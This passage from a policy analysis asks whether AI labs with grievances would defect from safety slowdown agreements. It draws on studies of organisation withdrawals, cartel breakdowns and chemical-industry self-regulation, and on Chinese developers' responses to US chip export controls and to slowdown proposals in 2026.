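A state that leaves an international organisation is a better comparison for a lab in a safety agreement, because both have joined something and accepted obligations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, count 488 such exits since 1914. Their 2019 statistical work covered 493 organisations and about 200 withdrawals since 1945. The main predictors were geopolitical, as states tended to leave when their preferences diverged from those of other members and when other members had left. Levels of democracy came next. They found that nationalism was not the key driver, although other researchers have since disputed that.

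Diverging preferences are a kind of grievance, since the state wants the organisation to do something else. Cooley and colleagues would call such a state a reformist. The link between one exit and the next is harder to interpret, because a departure may encourage others or several members may be reacting to the same event.

Withdrawal is usually lawful, and most states keep paying their dues during the notice period, so records of withdrawal are weak evidence about defection. The difference would matter a great deal in a slowdown, because rivals could prepare if a lab gave six months' notice but not if it secretly started a forbidden training run.

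Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that withdrawals are typically strategic and have negative consequences, that states often use them to seek changes in the organisation, and that many are temporary. An aggrieved lab that left a safety agreement might therefore be seeking better terms. Whether it got them would depend on what the other members did after it left, as in the models of self-enforcing agreements.

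An international organisation usually survives when a member leaves. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt any general link between withdrawal and an organisation's death. In an earlier version, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, they argue that an exit can even strengthen an organisation, but that the danger grows when a larger share of the members leaves. An agreement among AI labs to slow down would probably be less durable. Many international organisations still have plenty to do without one member, but in an agreement among five labs, a single exit would remove a fifth of the membership.

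### How cartels resemble a slowdown

A cartel is a group of companies that agree to compete less, usually by limiting output or fixing prices. Like a joint slowdown, it is vulnerable because each member gains by exceeding its limit while the others keep to theirs. A producer with a quota of 10,000 tonnes can sell 12,000 while the others' restraint keeps the price high. Similarly, a lab could train a larger model than the agreement allows while its rivals comply.

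A cartel takes money from its customers and gives it to its members, while a safety agreement is supposed to protect the public. A lab that breaks such an agreement adds to a danger it shares, which should make cheating somewhat less attractive than in a cartel. But nobody can point to the accident that a slowdown prevented, whereas a cartel's members can see their extra profits every quarter.

Governments also try to destroy cartels, but they might help enforce a slowdown. A lawful safety agreement could have public inspectors and enforceable contracts, which an illegal cartel lacks. Customers have already gone to court over whether an agreement among competing labs to slow down would itself be an illegal cartel.

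### Cheating, quarrels and outsiders

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) found that causes other than cheating by members were often more important in cartels' collapse, though economists had long assumed that cheating was the reason. It compared statistical samples assembled by Paul Eckbo, James Griffin and Suslow with case studies of 19 industries, covering 50 cartel episodes.

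| Sample | Episodes | Cheating or disagreement | Entry or substitute products | War and other outside shocks | Antitrust action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample | 23 | 44% | 26% | 30% | – |
| Eckbo, second sample | 29 | 59% | 41% | – | – |
| Griffin | 54 | 33% | 33% | 50%, including antitrust | – |
| Suslow | 71 | 24% | 16% | 42% | 18% |
| Case studies | 50 | about 30% | just over a third | 15% | just over 10% |

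Griffin's figures add up to more than 100% because some of those cartels had several causes of failure. The other statistical samples also combine cheating with disagreement, which hides the distinction that matters most here. The case studies separate the two, and in them, cartels broke up over open disputes about terms much more often than over secret cheating. Bargaining problems, such as disagreements over how to divide the market, ended about a quarter of the 50 episodes, while cheating ended three.

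This is some reason, though not a strong one, to expect an aggrieved lab to demand a better deal before it cheats. The evidence is limited because Levenstein and Suslow chose the case studies for their quality, and successful cartels tend to leave better records. The table also counts only the cheating that ended a cartel. Many cartels tolerated a little cheating for years, since the other members lost only a few sales. A slowdown might not be able to tolerate even a little, because one hidden training run could cause a disaster even if the agreement survived.

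In the case studies, cartels failed most often because outside companies entered the market. High prices attract these companies, and they can grow quickly. Chinese producers of vitamin B6 went from 3% of world sales in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel gave up. A slowdown by the leading labs would create a similar opening for any developer outside it. These developers may not object to the agreement, because it is good for their business.

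A single strong company can undermine a cartel by staying out of it. Monsanto, a large and growing producer of the animal-feed additive methionine, refused to join the methionine cartel, which soon had little effect on prices. Rhône-Poulenc, one of the members, later confessed to the authorities about that cartel in return for lighter treatment in another case. It did not mention its cartel in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market. Revealing the unprofitable cartel while hiding the profitable one looks much more like calculation than resentment.

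### Which cartels last

In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied what keeps cartel members together by examining 81 international cartels that US or European authorities had caught since 1990. Their data covered 654 years of collusion, and the average cartel lasted about eight years.

Antitrust authorities ended 49 of the cartels through investigations that no member had prompted. Another 17 ended after a member applied for amnesty, reporting the cartel in exchange for leniency. Of the remaining 15, six ended mainly because of cheating and seven mainly because of growing competition from outsiders, while two endings are unexplained. Levenstein and Suslow group these 15 with the 17 amnesty cases as "natural deaths", because they count an amnesty application as a form of defection by a member that has decided it would do better without the cartel.

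That makes 32 natural deaths in 654 years, or about 5% a year. The next table shows how a cartel's features changed the risk. A hazard ratio of 2 means that a cartel with that feature was twice as likely to die in any given year, other things being equal.

| Feature of the cartel | Hazard ratio | A 5% yearly risk becomes roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Members compensate each other for missed quotas | 0.14 | 0.7% |
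| A trade association helps to run it | 0.22 | 1% |
| One additional member | 0.94 (not significant) | 4.7% |
| A member earns too little to cover its interest payments | 3.41 | 17% |
| Members have retaliated against a cheat | 4.11 | 21% |

The figure for members in financial trouble comes from a separate calculation covering 73 cartels. All these estimates are imprecise because there were so few cartel deaths. For a cartel with a member in financial trouble, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 10.

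The finding about distressed members matches what the repeated-game model predicts for a start-up close to bankruptcy. For AI, this suggests that a lab running out of money is a concern, whatever it thinks of the agreement. General interest rates had no detectable effect in this sample. But *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, a study by the same researchers of more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found that break-ups were more likely when real interest rates were high, which also points to impatience.

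Of the remedies in these records, compensation comes closest to resolving a member's complaint. In the vitamin A cartel, a company that was selling more than its share had to slow its sales. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from the members that had fallen short. A slowdown in AI development could copy this by making a lab that exceeded its compute limit buy unused allowance from labs below theirs, which would give those labs something in return for their restraint.

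The hazard ratio probably exaggerates the benefit of compensation. Members have to trust each other before they can set up a compensation scheme, and that trust may be what kept the cartel together. Also, Levenstein and Suslow recorded whether a cartel had ever used compensation but not when it began, and a cartel that lasted longer had more years in which to start. This would make compensation look protective even if it did nothing. The same bias should make retaliation look protective too, so the finding that cartels with retaliation ended sooner is, if anything, understated.

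However, retaliation doesn't necessarily end cartels, and may just be a sign of a deeper quarrel. When the pipe manufacturer Løgstør refused terms proposed by ABB, the industry leader, ABB reacted angrily and prices in major markets fell by 20%, but the companies kept meeting. The finding also doesn't contradict Friedman's model, because nearly all the cartels threatened to punish cheats, and a threat that works seldom has to be carried out. In Suslow's study of cartels between the world wars, those that had agreed on penalties in advance lasted longer.

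None of this measures grievance directly, though a few cases come close. One member of a cartel in laminated tubes applied for amnesty because the agreement shut it out of the United States, where it wanted to sell. It betrayed the agreement over lost market access, but the agreement itself had caused the loss. A lab whose chips or customers a government had taken away would have less reason to blame its partners, and might gain nothing by betraying them. In another case, the pipe cartel tried to drive a competitor called Powerpipe out of business. Powerpipe had good reason to feel wronged, but it had no promise to break. It complained to the European Commission, which investigated, and an excluded AI developer might also go to the authorities.

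### The chemical industry's voluntary code

Industry-run safety programmes are closer in purpose to an AI safety agreement. The best-studied is Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted in 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Every member company had to take part. The programme listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets for cutting pollution and graded its own progress. The association could expel persistent offenders but never did so in the programme's first decade.

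King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They added up each plant's releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with the amount expected from a plant of the same size in the same line of business. The companies that took part in self-regulation tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than the rest.

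Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but only non-members improved faster after the programme began than before. The difference between the groups was statistically significant in the simpler comparisons, but not when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left partway through. The safest reading is that the programme showed no sign of helping, and that there is weaker evidence that it did harm.

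King and Lenox blame opportunism. A dirty company could join to look like the others, then do little. A member that set itself an easy target and met it had kept its promise, so doing little wasn't necessarily defection. Such a company needn't have had a grievance either, since nobody had shut these companies out of a market or denied them supplies, and many were among the largest in the industry. A safety programme can therefore be ineffective even when its members are content, if it requires little of them and nobody checks.

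Later research qualifies this result. Companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways that also affect their pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this by using factors that influence a company's decision to join but shouldn't directly affect its plants' pollution. With data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they too found the programme counterproductive. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they applied a similar method to accidents at 2,963 plants and found that members' safety improved.

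One possible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and may kill its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. If so, AI developers might keep an agreement to prevent accidents that would hurt them but neglect one that mainly protects the public, such as a limit on helping users commit fraud. This would apply whether or not a developer was dissatisfied with the status quo.

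Stronger enforcement may help. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005. King argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, that the more effective programmes use outside pressure to discipline members, often have third parties check compliance, and give members a forum for renegotiating the rules. The forum would matter most to a member with a complaint.

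King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where the operators' own safety institute appears to have worked well. The institute had fewer members, regulation had reduced competition among them, and a government regulator backed it. Twice, the institute gave the regulator its private assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The frontier labs are also few, but they compete much harder, and no single regulator could shut down both an American lab and a Chinese one.

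## Exclusion from compute: the conduct of Chinese developers

Chinese AI developers have had a clear grievance since October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Among real companies, they come closest to the laggards in the proposed experiment who were put behind by a rule. But no comparable group of labs fell equally far behind through bad luck, and Chinese developers also have less money than American ones, so what they did is clearer than how much of it the controls caused.

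### Four years of changing controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began by limiting chip performance, and Nvidia responded by designing chips just below the limits. The October 2022 controls covered its A100 and H100 chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, which exchange data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. This slows training, because a large model is trained across many chips that constantly share results. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used the H800 anyway. When BIS restricted the A800 and H800 in 2023, Nvidia offered the H20, which has less processing power and is better suited to running a model than training one.

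The second Trump administration tightened export controls and then loosened them. By May 2025 BIS had restricted the H20, and in August it approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. That December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best chip, the H200, for a 25% payment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). This was a large concession, since the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20 by an estimate cited in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

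The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect on 15 January 2026. The bureau had presumed it would refuse any application to sell H200s to China. Now it would judge each application separately, provided that shipments to China stayed at or below half of shipments to American customers.

Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. In February an official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's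 *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

Sales then grew quickly, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

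Two days later, the US government also restricted renting computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 570 chips at the top of the January rule's range would reach it, so the rule covers anything close to the scale of frontier training. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Reuters reported that month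 that the rule had affected Moonshot, the start-up that makes the Kimi models.

| Route to advanced Nvidia chips | Before 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company buys H200s for use in mainland China | BIS presumes it will refuse | BIS decides case by case, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| A Chinese company buys chips for its own operations abroad | BIS requires a licence and presumes it will refuse | No change |
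| A Chinese company rents from a foreign data centre | Many companies treat this as legal | The data centre needs a licence above the threshold |

The rule in the middle row dates from November 2023, though some exporters doubted that it still applied. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that it did, but allowed existing data centres to continue for the time being. The legality of past renting is less certain. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements on this point contestable.

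Different parts of the US government seem to have wanted different things. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had spent recent months pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster. But BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule on renting compute. A Chinese lab planning a two-year training programme could not have predicted which chips it would be able to use.

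Beijing also kept Nvidia's chips out. After Washington allowed the H20, Chinese officials raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip Nvidia had designed for China. In 2026 they required companies to get permission before importing H200s and encouraged them to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary," according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. A lab without H200s in the spring of 2026 may therefore have had as much reason to blame its own government as the American one.

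### What developers did without the chips

One response was to train more efficiently. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society, a critic of the controls, points out that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the controls. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he counts DeepSeek's methods among the "innovations born of constraint." American labs also had reasons to improve efficiency, so some of these advances would probably have come without the controls.

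Anthropic, which wants stricter controls, doubts that efficiency can make up for missing chips. Its *2028* (2026) argues that finding better training methods itself takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to run many experiments. Another problem for Chinese labs is that they usually publish their methods in detail, as Graylin notes, so an American rival with several times as many chips can use them too.

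Some developers also turned to Chinese chips. The research firm TrendForce projected that these would make up half of China's AI chip market in 2026, CSIS reports. That share overstates how close China is to independence, because the controls keep the market small. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In 2024 the United States also restricted China's access to the fast memory that AI chips need, which Chinese factories can't yet make in large quantities.

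Chinese developers are starting to use Chinese chips to train models as well as run them. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* reports that Alibaba said in November it would train its next model on them, and that DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for some of its training. A researcher quoted there estimated that China had about 10% of the world's AI computing power and that only about a third of this came from Chinese-made chips, which would be around 3% of the world's total. The researcher attributed another third to chips imported under licence or before the controls, and the rest to smuggled chips. The smuggled share is the least certain, because smuggling seemed to peak between late 2024 and the middle of 2025, but smugglers may have become better at hiding it.

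The controls account for only part of the investment in Chinese chips. Beijing adopted a national plan for a complete semiconductor industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rule, and has since put tens of billions of dollars into chips and AI. The controls gave Chinese developers a reason to buy products that their government was already paying for, and probably made it easier for officials to insist that they do.

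Until November 2026, renting compute abroad was the simplest alternative for companies that could afford it. Anthropic, citing the *Financial Times*, says that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This got around the purpose of the controls, whether or not it broke them. It also made those companies dependent on a route that Washington could close. The data centre operators now face problems too, and Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research, quoted by EconoTimes, expects projects in the region to struggle to find funding and customers.

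### The dispute over distillation

A developer can also learn from a rival's finished model through distillation. This takes far less compute than discovering everything from scratch, though Anthropic notes that it still requires a minimum amount.

Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of setting up thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill its models, despite rules that bar them from using those models. It calls the practice industrial espionage, and OpenAI and Google have condemned it too. Anthropic thinks Chinese models have stayed close to the frontier mainly because of distillation, chips obtained through loopholes, and the skill of Chinese researchers.

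Graylin thinks this gives Chinese researchers too little credit. They publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and Graylin maintains that most labs, including American ones, distil their own models and one another's. American labs can detect distillation more easily because their models run on their own computers. Most leading Chinese models are free to download, so their makers can't see who is learning from them. For example, the American company Cursor built a coding model on a Kimi model but advertised it as its own.

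Neither argument establishes how much of China's progress came from distillation. Chinese researchers' high share of published papers shows that they are capable, but they can also copy other developers' models. Anthropic sells the models it accuses others of copying, and it would gain from stricter enforcement. The law was also unsettled in May 2026, when Anthropic asked Congress to make clear that such distillation was illegal.

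Chip controls make distillation more attractive, but a developer with no grievance may also want a cheap copy of a better product. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a way to avoid the cost of building one's own training data. An American start-up has that motive too. Distillation may break a rival's terms of service or the law, but the Chinese labs were not defecting from a safety agreement, because they had not joined one with their American rivals.

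### Why Chinese labs gave their models away

Publishing a model's weights lets a developer win users without supplying the computing power to serve them. For a lab short of chips this is a real advantage, since customers run the model on their own machines or rent them from someone else. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in its spring 2026 report, more than American ones, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). (Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but the figure is Hugging Face's.)

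The companies had other reasons to release their models openly. Graylin says Alibaba published its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud business, DeepSeek to recruit researchers, and MiniMax to win over software developers. They were mainly competing with one another. These motives would exist without chip controls, and they can also lead companies to withhold models. By May 2026 Anthropic saw Chinese labs beginning to withhold their best models, and Graylin describes an argument inside Alibaba about whether open release was costing it revenue.

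Open release matters for safety because nobody can recall a published model or stop a user from removing its safeguards. A developer that has lost its chips can still publish a model, as the earlier discussion of Powell's condition suggested. But Chinese labs also published models when their access to foreign compute was fairly good, so they were not using open release to punish anyone.

### Racing harder while falling behind

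In November 2026 several Chinese developers reported delays. Tencent said its next model would be late and development would slow. Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly for a year and to regain its earlier pace only in 2028. Reuters reported that Z.AI was behind schedule with its next model and that Moonshot thought the time between its major releases could double.

Moonshot had looked very strong only weeks earlier. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the model led all open-weight models on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

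These facts are compatible, because a model reflects the compute its developer had months earlier. Moonshot finished K3.1 Pro before the rule on renting took effect, so the model's strength is not evidence that the rule was harmless. The delays also don't prove that the rule caused the whole slowdown. The rule was days old when most of the news came out, and existing customers still had most of their 90 days left. Some of the slowdown probably came from earlier shortages, and a company that is late for other reasons might find it convenient to blame the US government.

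A late model is also weak evidence of how hard its developer is trying. Suppose a lab loses a quarter of its compute, and its engineers respond by making training 20% more efficient. They are trying harder, but their next model will still be late because the lab can do only 90% as much training as before. Alibaba seems to be in roughly this position. It is moving its training to unfamiliar chips, which takes extra work, and planning to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI, even as its growth slows.

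By early December, none of these companies had announced that it was leaving the frontier, although the discouragement effect might have led us to expect some to. A lab can rely on its existing chips for a while, so they may still leave later. Sun expects specialised labs such as Z.AI and Moonshot to struggle most, and DeepSeek to cope better because it is used to working with less. A large company can fund AI from its other businesses, so Tencent may be able to compete at a loss for much longer than Moonshot.

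By the end of 2026, the controls had slowed Chinese developers, as their supporters wanted. It is harder to tell whether the controls also made these developers less careful. A lab waiting for chips has no finished model to rush out, so the pressure to skip tests may come later, when the model is ready and overdue.

### What the companies want and what Beijing wants

Chinese companies and the Chinese government often want different things, though much of the debate treats China as a single competitor. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who described the effect of being able to buy American chips as "huge, really huge." The executive also dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards making its own chips. Beijing has repeatedly discouraged such purchases. In the terms of Cooley and colleagues, the executive sounds like a positionalist, who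 would accept the present market with a larger share of its chips, whereas Beijing wants a supply that Washington can't cut off.

The government can also respond in ways no lab could. It has restricted exports of rare earths, which chipmakers and many other manufacturers need, and used antitrust law against Nvidia. But it has less control over the labs than outsiders often assume. Graylin says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's advances before they became famous in January 2025. Still, Beijing can give the labs orders when it thinks national interests are at stake, and it has pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

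A statement from a Chinese ministry is therefore weak evidence about what Moonshot or DeepSeek would do if free to choose, though it may be good evidence about what the government will let them do.

### Beijing's answer to the slowdown proposals

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. It also urged the US government to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to keep Chinese companies out of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan remarks that the ministry treated an executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

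At a forum in Hong Kong, senior Chinese advisers again rejected calls to slow AI development, Kanchwala reported on 3 December in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "development is paramount." Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace.

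The demand about chips may have caused the refusal, or it may only have supplied a justification for it. Suppose that staying out of a slowdown is worth 1.5 to a Chinese lab under the present controls. If joining would be worth 2 with better access to chips and 1 without it, the lab refuses because it is denied the chips. But if joining would be worth only 1.2 even with the chips, because a slowdown would freeze the lab in second place, the lab would refuse either way.

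There is good evidence for the first reading. Chinese critics focused on the combination of requests. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted by Stan, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. The complaint is understandable, because in the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the follower catches up before the two firms slow down together. Amodei asked the follower to slow down and also wanted to take away its means of catching up.

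The second reading draws on objections that would remain even if every control disappeared. In September, Chinese commentators also said that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors and prepare for its stock market listing. In the December remarks that Kanchwala reports, Gao and Gong cited the importance of development and the lack of evidence, and neither mentioned chips. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted by Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, did not believe the calls for a slowdown, saying that every company wanted the others to slow down while it kept running.

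American politicians gave much the same answer. In the same week as the commerce ministry's attack, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China. Nobody had denied the United States chips, so fear of losing a race is evidently enough to make a government refuse a moratorium.

The second reading therefore seems somewhat more likely to be right about the slowdown itself. But the chip demand still gave Beijing an easy way to discredit the whole proposal, and it must have made it awkward for any Chinese lab that liked the idea to say so. The advisers' silence on chips in December is not conclusive, because they spoke roughly two weeks after the rule on renting took effect and may have seen no need to mention it.

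Beijing has agreed to some kinds of cooperation. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. Gong wanted to put the system into practice by agreeing on what counts as an accident and which accidents the two sides must report. Gao was willing to restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. The measures they would accept resemble the agreements in Barrett's models, which attract members by requiring little of them. A country that is behind gives up almost nothing by joining a notification system, but it could lose the race by agreeing to a slowdown. It's unclear how much even the notification system will achieve, since the two sides did not appear to follow up on it at a summit in Shenzhen in November.

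All of this evidence concerns refusals to join an agreement, and those refusals came from officials, advisers and commentators. No Chinese developer had made a promise to slow down that it could break, so we can't tell from this whether an aggrieved Chinese lab would keep an agreement once it had joined.

### Moonshot's decision to leave out cyberattack material

Before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, which a simple theory of grievance would not predict. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement.

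Removing the material was a real but modest sacrifice for Moonshot, which had as good a reason as any company to resent the existing order. The chip controls had been in force for four years, and the American labs it competes with were asking for stricter ones. Moonshot had no agreement with those labs that required the removal. The removal was also a sensible safeguard for a model that anyone can modify, because users can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests but will find it harder to add knowledge the model never had.

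Moonshot may have had commercial motives too. It supplies models to American customers, and a reputation for helping hackers could lose it that business or give Washington a reason to ban it. If so, access to the American market encouraged restraint, and losing that access would remove the incentive. Leaving out data also takes hardly any compute, which Moonshot was short of, so the decision fits the earlier suggestion that a lab limited by its chip supply gains little from cutting safety during training. It doesn't show that Moonshot would accept a measure that delayed it by months. A model that scores 81% on a hacking test is also still dangerous in the wrong hands.

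The decision also came before the rule on renting. Moonshot's next major model will be a better test, because the company will probably be more aggrieved, further behind and in more of a hurry.

### Whether the controls make agreement more likely

Anthropic argues that the controls make AI development safer as well as helping the United States. If Chinese labs are close behind, it says, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. It thinks stricter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which would give American labs time to be careful and put Washington in a stronger position to negotiate over safety. Anthropic also fears that the Chinese government would use the most advanced AI for repression and war, and says that Chinese labs' safety practices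 lag behind American ones.

This partly agrees with the race models, where a big enough lead can make both sides more careful. But in those models, a desperate laggard that could still win is a danger. A Chinese lab two or three months behind could be in that position, though one two years behind probably isn't. Controls that widen the gap slowly, with many exceptions, could keep labs in that position for a long time. A leader also might not spend its extra time on safety, since Anthropic's rivals might use it to get further ahead.

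Graylin argues that the controls harden the rivalry. They push China to build its own supply of chips, which will leave Washington with less to bargain with once China has one. They also use up goodwill, because "every diplomatic channel closed over chips is a safety conversation not happening." Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, so neither will try without trusting the other to join in. Graylin's remedy is to narrow the controls to military uses and the worst weapons, and to talk more about shared dangers.

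The record so far only partly supports this argument. China wanted its own chips long before 2022, and it discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips even after Washington relaxed the rules. The two governments also announced their dialogue on AI risks while most of the controls were in force, so disputes over chips don't rule out talking about safety. Graylin concedes that the controls have slowed Chinese chipmakers in the short term and serve real security purposes. But the claim about bargaining power seems right, because an offer to relax a control gives Washington leverage only while Chinese labs still want what the control restricts.

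So far, Washington has not used its controls to bargain for safer AI. The January rule required sellers to show that American customers had enough chips, that Chinese buyers would keep out unauthorised users, and that an independent lab had checked the chips' performance. It didn't require buyers to test their models or report accidents, so a Chinese lab that took more care than its rivals was no more likely to get an H200.

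## Regulation and licensing: complaints that the rules favour incumbents

Chinese developers complain mainly about chips. In the United States and Europe, developers outside the leading group complain more about rules, and they are most suspicious of rules that the leading labs propose. They call such proposals regulatory capture, meaning that an industry's strongest companies get the government to regulate it in their favour.

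### Whom the 2026 proposals would bind

The strictest proposal came from Amodei in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared frontier models to aircraft. He wanted qualified third parties to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government would be able to block or reverse a model's release.

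A legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay narrows this to very large companies. It covers a developer only if its models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and it either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Lawmakers could choose how much power to give the regulator. In a strong version, the agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release new models until it had corrected a violation and, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use. In a weaker version, the agency would have to go to court to impose any of these measures.

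President Trump signed an order on 2 June for a voluntary system in which developers can let the government vet a frontier model for up to a month before release, as PBS reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, quotes a clause that rules out mandatory licensing. In August officials told a group of companies that the system would cover closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but they did not clearly define either phrase. They also exempted open-weight models, though Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that they were considering including them.

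Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body resembling FINRA, the US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation funded by brokers and supervised by a government agency. Brokers that deal with the public have to join, so its rules bind small firms as well as large ones, though it reserves some board seats for the small ones. An AI version could bind a few labs or the whole industry, depending on who had to join.

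Other proposals would slow development. In July, lab employees asked the US government for tools to do this in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which set no limits itself. In September, Amodei (2026) set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with much the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.

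At the end of that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept tests and audits, admit embedded evaluators and pace their progress. It would also limit how fast developers could use AI to improve AI.

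In early December 2026, no American law required a developer to get a licence before releasing a model. The critics mostly objected to rules they expected or feared. In Powell's terms, they worried more about the market share that future rules would leave them than about their present share.

### What the critics expect to lose

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving that job (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). The DMV, or department of motor vehicles, is the state office that Americans associate with long queues. Sacks expected AI models to queue for approval while Chinese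 developers, under no such constraint, caught up.

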